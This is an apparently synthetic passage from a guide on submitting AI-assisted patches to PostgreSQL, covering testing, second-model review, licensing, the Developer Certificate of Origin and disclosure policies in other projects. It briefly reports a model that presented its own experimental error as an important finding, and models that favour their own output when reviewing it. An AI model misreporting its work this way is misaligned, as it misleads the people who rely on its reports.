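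A permissions test covers only the attacks that the engineer thought of, and an upgrade test covers only the old databases that she built, so passing these tests does not prove that the patch is secure or that every upgrade will work.

### Automatic testing by the project

Once the patch is in a commitfest, CFBot builds it and runs many of the project's tests on several operating systems. This can show that the code doesn't compile on Windows or that it conflicts with a recent commit. The engineer can run most of the same tests in her own online copy of the source code before sending the patch to reviewers.

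A clean CFBot result mostly shows that the patch hasn't broken existing features. The only tests of the new feature are the ones that came with the patch, which the same model may have written. CFBot also can't check whether the code is clear or whether anyone needs it, so the sprintf() patch could have passed on every system.

### How often passing code is good enough

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 real issues. Most of the patches had already passed automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

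Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

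METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, but each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The results show that a submitter can't rely on a passing test suite to predict that a maintainer will accept a patch. They don't establish the rejection rate for a 2026 model working on PostgreSQL's C code, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the typical human fix changed only about 17 lines of Python.

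Ordinary tests also often miss security flaws. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that they could complete either safely or with a known type of flaw. The code was flawed in 45% of cases. Veracode chose tasks where such flaws were likely and tested languages such as Java and Python, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code. PostgreSQL's C code also has different risks, especially memory errors.

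Models have improved a great deal since these tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's November results. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeeded half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. An engineer can reasonably expect a current model to write a substantial patch that works. But a model may still fail half the time on such work, so she has to know whether a given patch works.

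Models do less well where success is hard to measure. In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also takes judgment to decide whether a patch belongs in PostgreSQL and whether someone will understand it in ten years.

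### Review by a second AI model

AI can also help the engineer look for faults. A model can read a long patch in minutes, trace a function's callers and suggest untested inputs. PostgreSQL developers discussed using models this way on committed code in an August 2026 thread called *scary patch contest*. Parragi was running a large set of checks with one model. With about 30% of the first round finished, the model had reported 22 issues with reproducers (short scripts that make a bug appear).

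With a reproducer, the engineer doesn't have to trust the model's opinion. If she runs the script and the server crashes, the bug is real, although she still has to decide whether the script used PostgreSQL in a permitted way. A review that finds no problems gives her nothing similar to check.

It is better to check code with a different model from the one that wrote it. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A more capable model may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater ability did not reduce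 this preference and could make it worse. Neither study tested PostgreSQL patches, but both give good reasons not to accept a model's approval of its own code.

A model can also mistakenly report its own error as a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A coding model could make a similar mistake with a badly designed speed test, reporting that an index is fast when the test never used it.

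Jesper Pedersen suggested in the *scary patch contest* thread that developers check whether several models agree, because one automatic review tool gave very different results depending on the model it used. Parragi also expected a second model to find some different bugs. A second model helps less if it tends to miss the same bugs as the first. Suppose each model misses 30% of serious bugs. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. If the second model misses two thirds of the bugs that the first one missed, both would miss 20%. Models trained on much of the same public code probably miss some of the same bugs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

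The engineer can make the second review more independent by giving the model the patch and the relevant source files but not the first model's explanation. She should ask for the most serious faults and a reproducer for each. Andrew Dunstan, another developer in the thread, wanted the project to use language models more methodically to find bugs, but as a supplement to human effort.

Sometimes the second reviewer should be a person. In June 2026, the PostgreSQL consultant Christophe Pettus posted *The PostgreSQL C Dialect*, a guide for extension developers that Claude had helped him expand from his notes. When someone asked whether a different model had checked every statement, Pettus replied that he had checked them himself.

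### How well people catch errors

Human reviewers also make errors. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written patches that their own projects had previously accepted. Some of this was probably taste, since they rated most of those patches at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They also had no automated tests and were reviewing old issues. Still, the result shows that experienced people can disagree about the same patch, so one person's approval is limited evidence even when that person knows the project well.

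Having a model write code may also make the engineer worse at checking it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic ran a randomized experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers used a Python library that was new to them. On a quiz about the library afterward, those who had AI help averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The experiment measured what people learned from a short task, not how many bugs they caught in a real patch, and an experienced PostgreSQL developer might lose much less. The result still supports making the engineer explain the design unaided, since she may feel that she understands code she has only watched a model write.

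### When checking takes longer than writing

AI saves the engineer time only if

prompting + reading + correcting < writing the code herself.

The comparison leaves out testing because the developer has to do it either way. Much of the time it takes to write code by hand is not spent typing. The developer learns how the code works as she writes it, but with AI-written code she has to learn this separately, as part of reading it.

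An engineer might need six hours to understand a problem in the code that replays the write-ahead log, and five minutes to type a three-line fix. If a model writes the three lines, she still needs most of the six hours before she can defend them, so the model saves her a few minutes at best. If it also writes a convincing but wrong explanation, she may lose an afternoon. A model could save her a day on long but routine work, such as writing 40 similar test cases for the Bloom filter index, because typing takes most of the time and each case is quick to check.

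Reading the model's code is also likely to take longer than writing her own when the model has produced far more code than the problem needs or used a design she doesn't know. She can then take Johnston's advice about the sprintf() patch and treat the code as a suggestion with an example, keeping the idea and writing a shorter version herself.

Evidence on speed is mixed. In early 2025, METR found that 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on average when they used AI on projects they knew well, but that result is now old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned people to one of two newer models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows rapid progress between the two models, but nobody worked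 without AI, and a program's running time is much easier to check than the safety of a database patch.

As models write more code, engineers' reading time limits how much they can check before submitting it. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, using AI models to estimate how long each would have taken to write by hand. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of code. Even if an engineer can check code four times as fast as she could write it, 24 hours' worth takes six hours to check. If she produces that much every day, she will have little time left to test it and will soon submit code she hasn't read.

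## Making sure the code may be submitted

A patch can pass every test and still contain code that the engineer has no right to contribute, such as 40 lines that a model reproduced from another company's database software. She therefore has to consider where the code came from as well as what it does, and the PostgreSQL project leaves most of this to her.

### The PostgreSQL License

PostgreSQL's *License* allows anyone to use, copy, change and redistribute the software free of charge. The only condition is that every copy keeps the copyright notice and the license text, which includes a warranty disclaimer. This is a permissive license, so a company can put PostgreSQL code in a closed-source product and sell it. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which covers MySQL, require anyone who distributes the program to share its source code.

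Only a copyright owner, or someone with the owner's permission, can license code in this way. By posting a patch, the engineer implicitly vouches that the code is hers or Google's to release, or that its owner already allows release on compatible terms. Google normally owns what she writes at work, because US law gives employers the copyright in their employees' work, as the essay *Permissive by choice, permanent by accident* explains. She therefore needs Google's agreement to release the code, not just its encouragement to use AI.

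According to the PostgreSQL wiki, posting a patch to a public list gives the project a "non-revocable right" to distribute it under the PostgreSQL License. An engineer can grant that right only if she has it. The wiki's checklist for the email accompanying a patch covers tests, documentation and performance, but not who wrote the code.

In *Patch license update to developer's FAQ* (2007), Momjian asked PostgreSQL contributors to point out any code they had taken from the public domain (code that nobody owns) or from a project with a compatible license. He told them not to post GPL code. Lane wrote in *Wiki editor request* (2018) that the project does not accept code if known patents bear on it. In the same exchange, Momjian said the project asks contributors not to study patented material. An engineer can follow that advice, but she can't promise that her model wasn't trained on such material,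 because companies train models on public text, which includes published patents.

PostgreSQL contributors don't have to sign anything. When Robert Haas was new to the project, he asked in *contributing patches* whether he needed to prove that his employer had no claim to his code. Lane replied that submissions had to fit the license, but the developers were "not picky about requiring paperwork to prove it". In 2014, Ivanov explained in *Corporate and Individual Contributor License Agreements (CLAs)* that his employer wouldn't let him contribute without a signed agreement. Lane answered that the community had rejected such agreements more than a dozen years earlier.

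PostgreSQL therefore relies on an implied license, permission that contributors give by their conduct. According to *Permissive by choice, permanent by accident*, no court has tested whether such a license holds for a patch that nobody requested. The weakness is much older than AI, and many projects share it. Producing OSS's *Copyright Assignment and Ownership* notes that most projects never collect agreements from contributors. This is usually fine, but occasionally someone sues, claiming that they own the code and never agreed to its release.

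### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Some projects ask contributors to promise explicitly that they have the right to submit their code. PostgreSQL's committers raised this option in May 2026. The usual promise is the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, or DCO. A contributor agrees to it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with her name to the patch. She must be able to certify clause (a), (b) or (c), and she always accepts (d).

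| Clause | What the contributor certifies | How it applies to AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | She created the contribution, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's license | It fits a draft that she has substantially rewritten, but it is doubtful if the model wrote everything |
| (b) | The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source license, and she may submit the modified version | It fits changes to existing PostgreSQL code, but she has to know what the earlier work was |
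| (c) | Another person certified the contribution and gave it to her directly, and she has not changed it | A model is not a person, so its output does not qualify |
| (d) | The contribution and her sign-off are public, and the project may keep a record of them indefinitely | It applies as usual |

Clause (a) doesn't include the words "to the best of my knowledge", which appear in clause (b). An engineer who signs (a) for a model-written function therefore states without qualification that she has the right to submit it, even though she can't trace where it came from.

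The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter has to review all the AI-written code, make sure it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The GCC compiler's *AI Policy* also reserves the sign-off for humans, but the project declines most AI-written code that is substantial enough to matter legally.

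A model can easily generate the text of a certificate. Santilli (2026), in *LLM policy*, describes asking the model gemma4 whether he could publish its code under the GPL. The reply was that he could, and that he owned the code. The model could not check whether the code resembled anyone else's, and the reply was probably wrong about the ownership.

### Whether anyone owns AI-written code

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025) explains when copyright protects AI output. A human author must have determined enough of the output's expressive elements. Creative changes to the output can qualify, as can human work that remains recognizable in it, but prompts alone are not enough. The Office based its conclusion about prompts on "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so it could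 revise that conclusion as tools give users more control.

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), compares prompting to commissioning a sculpture, citing a US case in which the organization that ordered one gave the sculptor detailed instructions. By FSFE's account, the courts treated those instructions only as ideas. Similarly, an engineer who asks for a Bloom filter index with two bits per value has supplied an idea, and the model writes the code that expresses it.

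A federal appeals court in Washington took the same view of authorship in March 2025, ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that Stephen Thaler could not register copyright in an image whose only listed author was a machine. Herrera may have had this ruling in mind when he objected to Claude's credit on the sprintf() patch. But Thaler's application claimed no human author, so the court did not have to decide how much human work copyright requires when a programmer and a model produce code together.

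European courts have reached similar results. FSFE describes a 2023 ruling in Prague that a prompt alone generally doesn't make someone an author, and a later ruling in Munich that denied protection to three AI-made logos. The Munich court accepted, though, that repeated prompting might give the output enough of the user's personality to be protected. British and Irish law can treat the person who arranged for a computer to make a work as its author, though no court has applied the British rule to a language model. The same function could therefore be under copyright in Britain but not in the United States.

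Most patches mix human and AI work. FSFE compares them to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. The Copyright Office protected the author's text and her arrangement of the book, but not the individual pictures. By analogy, an engineer who designs an index and assembles it from generated functions might have a copyright in the structure but not in the individual functions.

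This uncertainty matters less to PostgreSQL than to a copyleft project. If nobody owns a function, nobody can attach conditions to its use. A GPL project would lose the power to make others share their changes to that function, while PostgreSQL would lose little more than the power to insist on its copyright notice. Momjian's 2007 wording even allowed public-domain code, as long as the contributor pointed it out. The engineer doesn't have to claim ownership in the file either. *Copyright notice for contrib/cube?* quotes the project's FAQ, which asks contributors not to add their own copyright notices.

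### Whether the code copies someone else's

AI-written code that has no owner can still include code that someone owns. If the model reproduced a function from MySQL in the Bloom filter patch, PostgreSQL would be offering that function for use in closed products, which MySQL's license, the GPL, does not allow. Copying from a permissively licensed project can also violate its license if the model leaves out the required copyright notice. Reproducing PostgreSQL's own code, as many extensions do, creates maintenance problems but not this licensing problem.

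Exact copying seems to be uncommon. The best-known figure comes from 2021, when GitHub studied an early version of its Copilot coding tool and found word-for-word training code in about 0.1% of suggestions. Most of it was boilerplate that appeared in many projects. The suggestions were usually short, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a 2026 model copies code when it writes a whole patch.

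Developers in other projects have not reported many license violations involving AI. A participant in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* knew of none in the main Python code. On the mailing list for the Haskell compiler GHC, Andreas (2026) thought a person was more likely to break a license by carelessly copying from another project than by using a model. Both comments are impressions, and projects rarely find copied code unless they search for it.

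Searching for identical lines also misses some disputes. The maintainers of chardet, a Python library that detects a file's text encoding, used AI to rewrite it and replaced its copyleft license with a permissive one. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected. The participant in the Python discussion considered his claim entirely valid, though it did not concern word-for-word copying.

Lawsuits have given engineers little guidance so far. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in 2022. In 2024, the judge dismissed their claim that Copilot had stripped copyright information from their code, because they hadn't shown identical copies. He let their claim for breach of open-source licenses continue, and they appealed the dismissal. In a separate case, in which book authors sued Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that the company's training was fair use, a defense to infringement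 under US law, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. The authors had not complained about the model's output, so the ruling didn't decide what the model's users may publish.

In June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* still described the effect of training on licensing as undecided. The Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, thinks permissively licensed projects have more reason for concern because every widely used model was trained on copyleft code. PostgreSQL, which is permissively licensed, is therefore in a worse position here than on the question of ownership.

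Some AI vendors offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal costs if someone sues over the output. These promises usually have conditions, such as keeping the vendor's filter for copied code turned on. An indemnity protects the customer who has the contract, but it doesn't normally cover everyone who downloads PostgreSQL, and it doesn't give the project the right to keep distributing the code. It is also less useful when a Google engineer uses Google's own model, because Google would be indemnifying itself.

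### Whether anyone can certify the origin of AI output

In June 2026, the developers of PostGIS, an extension that adds geographic data to PostgreSQL, argued over whether to accept AI-written code. Obe (2026) wrote that there was no proof the output was stolen, and gave the example of a patch that appeared to be AI-written. It tackled a testing problem with the same function that PostGIS already used for similar problems, and Obe asked whether anything about it would look stolen if a person had sent it. (It also failed the tests.)

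Troxel (2026) replied that nobody had a credible argument that AI output is compatible with any free software license. He also objected to the idea that a project should accept code unless someone proves it infringes. He argued that contributors are supposed to have a positive reason to believe the licensing is in order, and that the DCO is an example of that expectation. By this standard, an engineer could hardly ever sign for AI-written code, since she can't trace a model's output to everything that influenced it. Replying to another of Troxel's messages, Santilli asked whether the project accepts contributions from people who have read books with all rights reserved.

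Troxel is right about who has to justify the licensing, and PostgreSQL puts that duty on the submitter too. But no programmer can trace every influence on her code, even when she writes it herself. She can usually remember whether she had another program's source open while she wrote, but a model's account of its sources is much less reliable. When she uses a model, she can honestly certify only what she gave it, what she changed and how she looked for copies. This is a narrower promise than clause (a) of the DCO, and a project that adopts the DCO would have to decide whether it is enough.

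The developers of Git, which PostgreSQL uses to track changes to its code, had a similar debate. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, proposed in June 2025 to forbid contributors from generating changes with AI. By October the developers were discussing a draft by another developer, Christian Couder, and whether reviewers should reject patches that looked AI-generated. Hamano (2025), in *SubmittingPatches*, preferred to reject patches that their senders could not explain. Reviewers would ask how the code works, why it is a good idea and where it came from.

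Couder thought the community could weigh signs that a patch was AI-generated as it would any other argument. Hamano answered that a submitter might insist they had written the patch, and nobody could settle the matter. In any case, the project was trying to avoid "accepting something the submitter has no rights to claim theirs", and asking the submitter about the code tested that better than guessing whether AI had written it.

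Hamano's questions also cover code that a person copied by hand, but they work only if reviewers insist on an answer to each. An engineer could explain every line of a function that her model had copied from MySQL and still have no right to submit it.

### What the engineer can check

The engineer has most control over what she gives the model. The Software Freedom Conservancy points out that most coding sessions start from existing source code, whose license affects the result. For the Bloom filter index, she can supply PostgreSQL's source and the published research, and keep MySQL's source out of the session. She should also leave out AlloyDB's private code unless Google has agreed to release it. If she saves her prompts and the model's drafts, as the Conservancy recommends, she can answer questions about the patch's origin years later.

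She can then search public code for distinctive parts of the patch, such as an odd comment, an unusual constant or the wording of an error message, since common lines appear in thousands of programs. If she finds a match, she needs to identify the original and its license. Apache Cloudberry's *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions*, from a database project built on PostgreSQL, tells contributors to leave out any snippet that a tool has reproduced from a GPL project, and to rewrite from scratch when in doubt. Renaming the variables would not be enough. She should put the copied code aside and work from the published description of the algorithm, because the algorithm is an idea that anyone may use.

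A search can't find a match in private code or in a project that is no longer online. The engineer also can't decide whether training on copyleft code affects the license of everything a model writes, or whether a court would uphold PostgreSQL's implied license. Google's lawyers can decide how much of that risk the company will accept, and Google's staff may be able to search the training data of its own models for a suspicious passage. The PostgreSQL project must make its own decision about whether to accept the same risk.

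## Telling reviewers that AI was used

Krishnamurthy's rule makes engineers accountable for their patches but does not cover whether they must tell PostgreSQL's reviewers that a model drafted the code. An engineer could follow the rule by explaining and repairing everything she submits, while the reviewers assume that she wrote it herself. The PostgreSQL project must decide whether that is acceptable, and other open-source projects reached very different answers in 2026.

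### Four kinds of rule

A project can judge every patch on its contents without asking whether AI was used. Reviewers then have no disclosure rule to enforce, but they can't tell whether the submitter spent a week or ten minutes on the design. Under a voluntary rule, the project asks contributors to mention AI use but does nothing if they don't. Under a mandatory rule, disclosure is a condition of acceptance. A ban makes labels unnecessary in theory, because contributors aren't supposed to submit AI-written code.

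The first three would let a Google engineer use AI as heavily as her employer wants, but if PostgreSQL adopted a ban, she would have to write her core patches by hand and use the model only for extensions and AlloyDB.

### Where PostgreSQL stands

PostgreSQL doesn't seem to have chosen a policy yet. Peter Eisentraut raised the matter at the committers' meeting at PGConf.dev in May 2026. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, he did so because AI tools had become pervasive and a new development cycle had just begun, so a policy or statement would help everybody. The notes mention the Linux kernel's "assisted by" label as an example, because its wording reinforces the idea that the model only assisted.

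Eisentraut agreed to email people for their itemized views, collate them and pick an existing template that seemed to match. Joe Conway, another committer, proposed a separate mid-year gathering to discuss AI. Neither plan seems to have produced a published policy by early December, though the committers may still be working on one.

In June, Percona, a company that supports open-source databases, argued for a policy in *Why PostgreSQL needs an AI usage policy* (2026). It starts by pointing out that contributors give their time, and in a way parts of their lives, to software that everyone can use without paying for a license. Reviewers of a Google engineer's patch are giving up some of that time, and they may reasonably want to know whether she put in a similar amount.

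Eisentraut planned to start from an existing template, so other projects' rules are the best guide to what PostgreSQL might adopt. But the only example in the notes is the kernel's rule, which has since had problems.

### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line

The kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, introduced its label in 2026. Anyone who used an advanced coding tool had to add an "Assisted-by" line to the patch, and leaving it out could hold up acceptance. The kernel's documentation gave this example:

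```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Claude is the AI tool, claude-3-opus is the model version, and Coccinelle and Sparse are programs that analyze C code. Contributors didn't have to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

Within months, developers were trying to cut the rule back. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model's name advertised a company's product and gave reviewers little information. Jonathan Corbet, in *coding-assistants* (2026), asked other developers whether they agreed and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels from patches. Jeff Layton wanted to delete the requirement, arguing in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that not everyone followed it and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information.

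Theodore Tso pointed out in the same thread that some developers can't name the model because they use unreleased products whose names aren't public. This could easily happen at Google, where engineers have their own versions of AI tools.

The maintainers decided to drop the label at a meeting in Prague on October 8. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the figures behind the proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 commits to the coming version of Linux had the label, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Several prominent maintainers supported the change, but they had not merged it by October 16.

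Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the decision in its headline. The proposal doesn't change the kernel's separate document on tool-generated content, which asks contributors to disclose their use of such tools. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post highly critical of the change, quotes a report of the meeting by the Linux news site LWN. According to the report, maintainers still wanted to know how a patch was made, but wanted that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

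Linux is therefore moving disclosure from the permanent record to the conversation with reviewers. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, already requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids "Assisted-by" lines, according to another LWN passage that a kernel developer quoted in July.

PostgreSQL would lose little by doing the same. The project keeps a public archive of pgsql-hackers, and its commit messages normally link to the discussion of the patch. Someone in 2030 who wants to know how a model was used can follow the link and read the engineer's original email.

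### A sample commit message

A submitter can include a draft commit message with her patch, and the committer may rewrite it. For the core version of the Bloom filter index, the engineer might send this:

```
Add an index based on Bloom filters

The index keeps 80 bits per row and sets two bits for each value. It may return false matches, which PostgreSQL checks against the table, but it must never miss a matching row.

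An LLM drafted the insertion and search code and 40 test cases. I designed the page layout and wrote the log-replay code by hand. I have read every line, and I worked out the expected test results before running the tests. I gave the model PostgreSQL's source and published research, but no other code.

Author: Ada Example
Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]
Discussion: (link to the pgsql-hackers thread)
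```

| Part of the message | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|
| "must never miss a matching row" | The mistake that would matter most, which the reviewer can test for before reading the code |
| "An LLM drafted…" | Where to look for duplicated functions and wrong assumptions about locks |
| "I designed… and wrote…" | Which decisions the engineer made herself and should be able to explain without help |
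| "I worked out the expected test results" | The tests are useful evidence even though the model typed them |
| "I gave the model…" | What she knows about the code's origin, which is less than a full guarantee |
| Author | Who must answer questions and repair the code |
| Assisted-by | That a model helped to write both the code and the tests, in a form that developers can search for later |
| Discussion | Where to find the objections and her answers |

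The words in square brackets follow a format that Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, suggested in Corbet's thread. PostgreSQL doesn't ask for it, and a committer might well delete the line. The middle paragraph is the useful part, because with only "Assisted-by: LLM", the reviewer couldn't tell whether the model had translated the commit message or written the whole index. One kernel developer, whom Brauner quotes in a July email, illustrated this with imaginary labels ranging from one for a translated commit message to one for a submitter who had let the model do everything and didn't know what any of it did.

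Even people who want to comply can be unsure what to write. In *Bad example?*, a discussion among Fedora Linux developers, one developer describes asking a colleague to disclose AI use. The colleague asked whether to write the literal words "generic LLM chatbot", which the policy gave as an example.

A model can also write "I have read every line" in a commit message. To prevent this, the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* requires contributors to write the disclosure themselves. They may ask a model to review it, but not to draft or rewrite it. Nobody can reliably check whether they comply, but contributors who write the disclosure themselves at least have to think about what they did.

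### Rules in related projects

The table runs roughly from the least to the most restrictive rule.

| Project | Kind of rule | What a contributor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Voluntary disclosure | Review and test the model's output; the project encourages her to mention AI |
| Apache Cloudberry | Disclosure of substantial use | Tick a box if AI generated a significant part; the "Assisted-by" line is optional |
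| Linux kernel | Required label, on its way out | Tell maintainers how she made the patch, preferably in the cover letter |
| PostGIS | Label for largely AI-written work | Name the model and the organization behind it |
| QGIS | Permissive, but under challenge | Keep a "human in the loop" |
| GDAL | Ban on most uses | Report any remaining use and say who or what wrote each part |

In August 2026, Debian, a Linux distribution made by volunteers, voted on whether to allow AI-assisted contributions. The ballot had eight proposals, one of which would have changed the project's founding Social Contract to ban them (Slashdot, *Debian is Voting on Whether to Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Contributors remain answerable for quality,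 correctness and licensing. They should discuss bulk work, such as mass automated patches, with the project first, and they must keep embargoed security bugs out of outside AI services unless explicitly authorized.

Apache Cloudberry is the closest of these projects to PostgreSQL. Its first guideline resembles Krishnamurthy's rule, since contributors can't blame the AI for a bug. Its threshold for disclosure is also sensible. Contributors needn't mention using a model to complete a function's signature, but they should tick the disclosure box if they use one to generate a whole new configuration setting, including the code that validates it. The patch then gets the same review as any other, but reviewers can concentrate on its architecture and logic.

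The PostGIS developers had more trouble agreeing. Troxel started their June debate by asking contributors to disclose any use of a model beyond helping them understand something. He had recently helped review an AI-written patch for hamlib, another open-source project. The code and its description were very wordy, and the reviewers spent a lot of time working out that the patch was misguided. He thought a trained engineer would have made much smaller changes and explained them more concisely.

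Ten days later, Obe wrote that the developers had decided on an "Assisted By" line for any contribution largely written by a model. Obe thought the line felt like marketing and might appear constantly if a core contributor used AI a lot. Obe also found it hard to say where disclosure should begin, since nobody writes "Assisted-By: DuckDuckGo" after finding a line of code through a search engine. Santilli had suggested giving a contributor's AI its own account, which would show the models it used, while the contributor merged the code and took responsibility for it. Troxel had already left the mailing list and stopped maintaining a PostGIS package.

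GDAL, a library that reads and converts geographic data, has a much stricter policy. *RFC 111* (Rouault, 2026) records nine votes in favor from the project's steering committee and a revision in May. According to Troxel, GDAL first tried a rule like QGIS's, which required a person to be in control and understand the code. GDAL's *LLM tool policy* now limits models to improved autocompletion and to repetitive changes that an ordinary program could make. The stated reason is that code is now plentiful but time to review and maintain it is still scarce. PostgreSQL has the same problem, but under GDAL's policy an engineer could not submit the AI-drafted Bloom filter index, however well she understood it.

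QGIS, a mapping program, has been moving toward GDAL's position. In March, Dawson (2026) proposed in *Floating an idea* to block AI-based contributions from everyone but core developers. By June, Dawson preferred GDAL's limits together with a clause from Godot, a game engine (*Tightening AI submission policy?*). *Add QEP428*, a third proposal that followed a discussion in September, would change the policy to "NOT ALLOWED".

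Godot's clause is worth borrowing even for a project that wants to allow AI. It lets contributors submit only code they fully understand and can explain. They must also disclose any part they didn't fully write, whether it came from a model, another person's idea or code copied from elsewhere. The clause would also help PostgreSQL with the copyright problem.

### What reviewers gain

The main argument for disclosure is that it helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. Reviewers used to be able to take a tidy patch with good comments as a sign that somebody had worked hard on it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that polished work no longer indicates effort or understanding, and gives this as one reason for Rust's new rules. A specific disclosure restores some of that information. It also lets volunteers decline to review AI-written code. Rust's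 contributors have to find a willing reviewer before they start writing.

It is less clear that reviewers should expect worse code in a labeled patch. Help Net Security cites OX Security's analysis of more than 300 repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. It found that AI-written code was no worse per line than human-written code, but there was so much of it that developers had less time to read and discuss it. If this also holds for PostgreSQL patches, reviewers who see the label should ask how carefully the submitter has read the code, as well as look for mistakes.

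Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects rules against particular tools and expects developers to understand what they are doing. But he gave a fairly full account of his own AI-assisted patch in October. The patch was meant to speed up reading when many processors use the same file. According to Slashdot, he said that Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of operations. They knew from his account who had done what, which they could not have learned from "Assisted-by: LLM", but they still had to find the fault themselves.

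Disclosure also records where code came from. LPAR reasonably objects that without labels, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a future rise in serious defects. If developers discover in 2028 that a certain model often mishandled locks, they will want to find every patch it helped to write. But they can do that only if the record includes the model's version, which the shorter label omits and Google may not want to publish. The engineer can keep the exact version with her saved prompts and drafts, and use it to check her own patches if such a problem is found.

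### Enforcement and stigma

The Linux figures show that a missing label can be weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Suppose that AI helped with half of the kernel's commits and that all the labels were truthful. Of every 100 commits, 10 would be labeled and 40 more would be AI-assisted but unlabeled. An unlabeled commit would then have a 44% chance (40 out of 90) of being AI-assisted. A reviewer who checked unlabeled commits less carefully would be giving less scrutiny to most of the AI-assisted ones (40 out of 50).

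Supporters of strict rules know that the rules can't catch everyone. In reply to Dawson's March proposal, Stefanos (2026) suggested that QGIS might require people to have around 50 accepted contributions before using AI tools. He admitted that the project couldn't enforce this and that people would use AI anyway, but said that would be fine as long as the code was good. He still expected the rule to help, because newcomers would have to put in more effort.

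Trying to detect AI use can wrongly flag people's own writing. GDAL treats very wordy, unlabeled contributions as a sign of AI, and maintainers may ignore or close them. But some people are wordy, and others write differently because English isn't their first language. Darafei, a PostGIS developer, recalled communities where non-British English made someone "not human enough", and argued that a spambot is unwelcome because of the spam.

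Requiring a label can also put the people who comply at a disadvantage. Caserta disclosed that Claude had helped with the sprintf() patch, and Herrera's reply attacked the credit as well as the code. The code deserved the criticism, but a contributor who read that exchange might decide not to mention AI in their next email. If reviewers regularly leave labeled patches until last, contributors will learn to stop labeling them, and only the most honest people and those unaware of the disadvantage will continue.

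PostgreSQL can reduce this problem by asking everyone the same questions about how their code works and where it came from, as Hamano proposed for Git, and it can still require honest answers. A forgotten label is easy to excuse, but an engineer who tells a committer that she wrote a function when a model wrote it has lied under her own name. That could damage her standing on the mailing list and with her employer, so she has a stronger reason to be truthful than an anonymous contributor does.

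### When most patches involve AI

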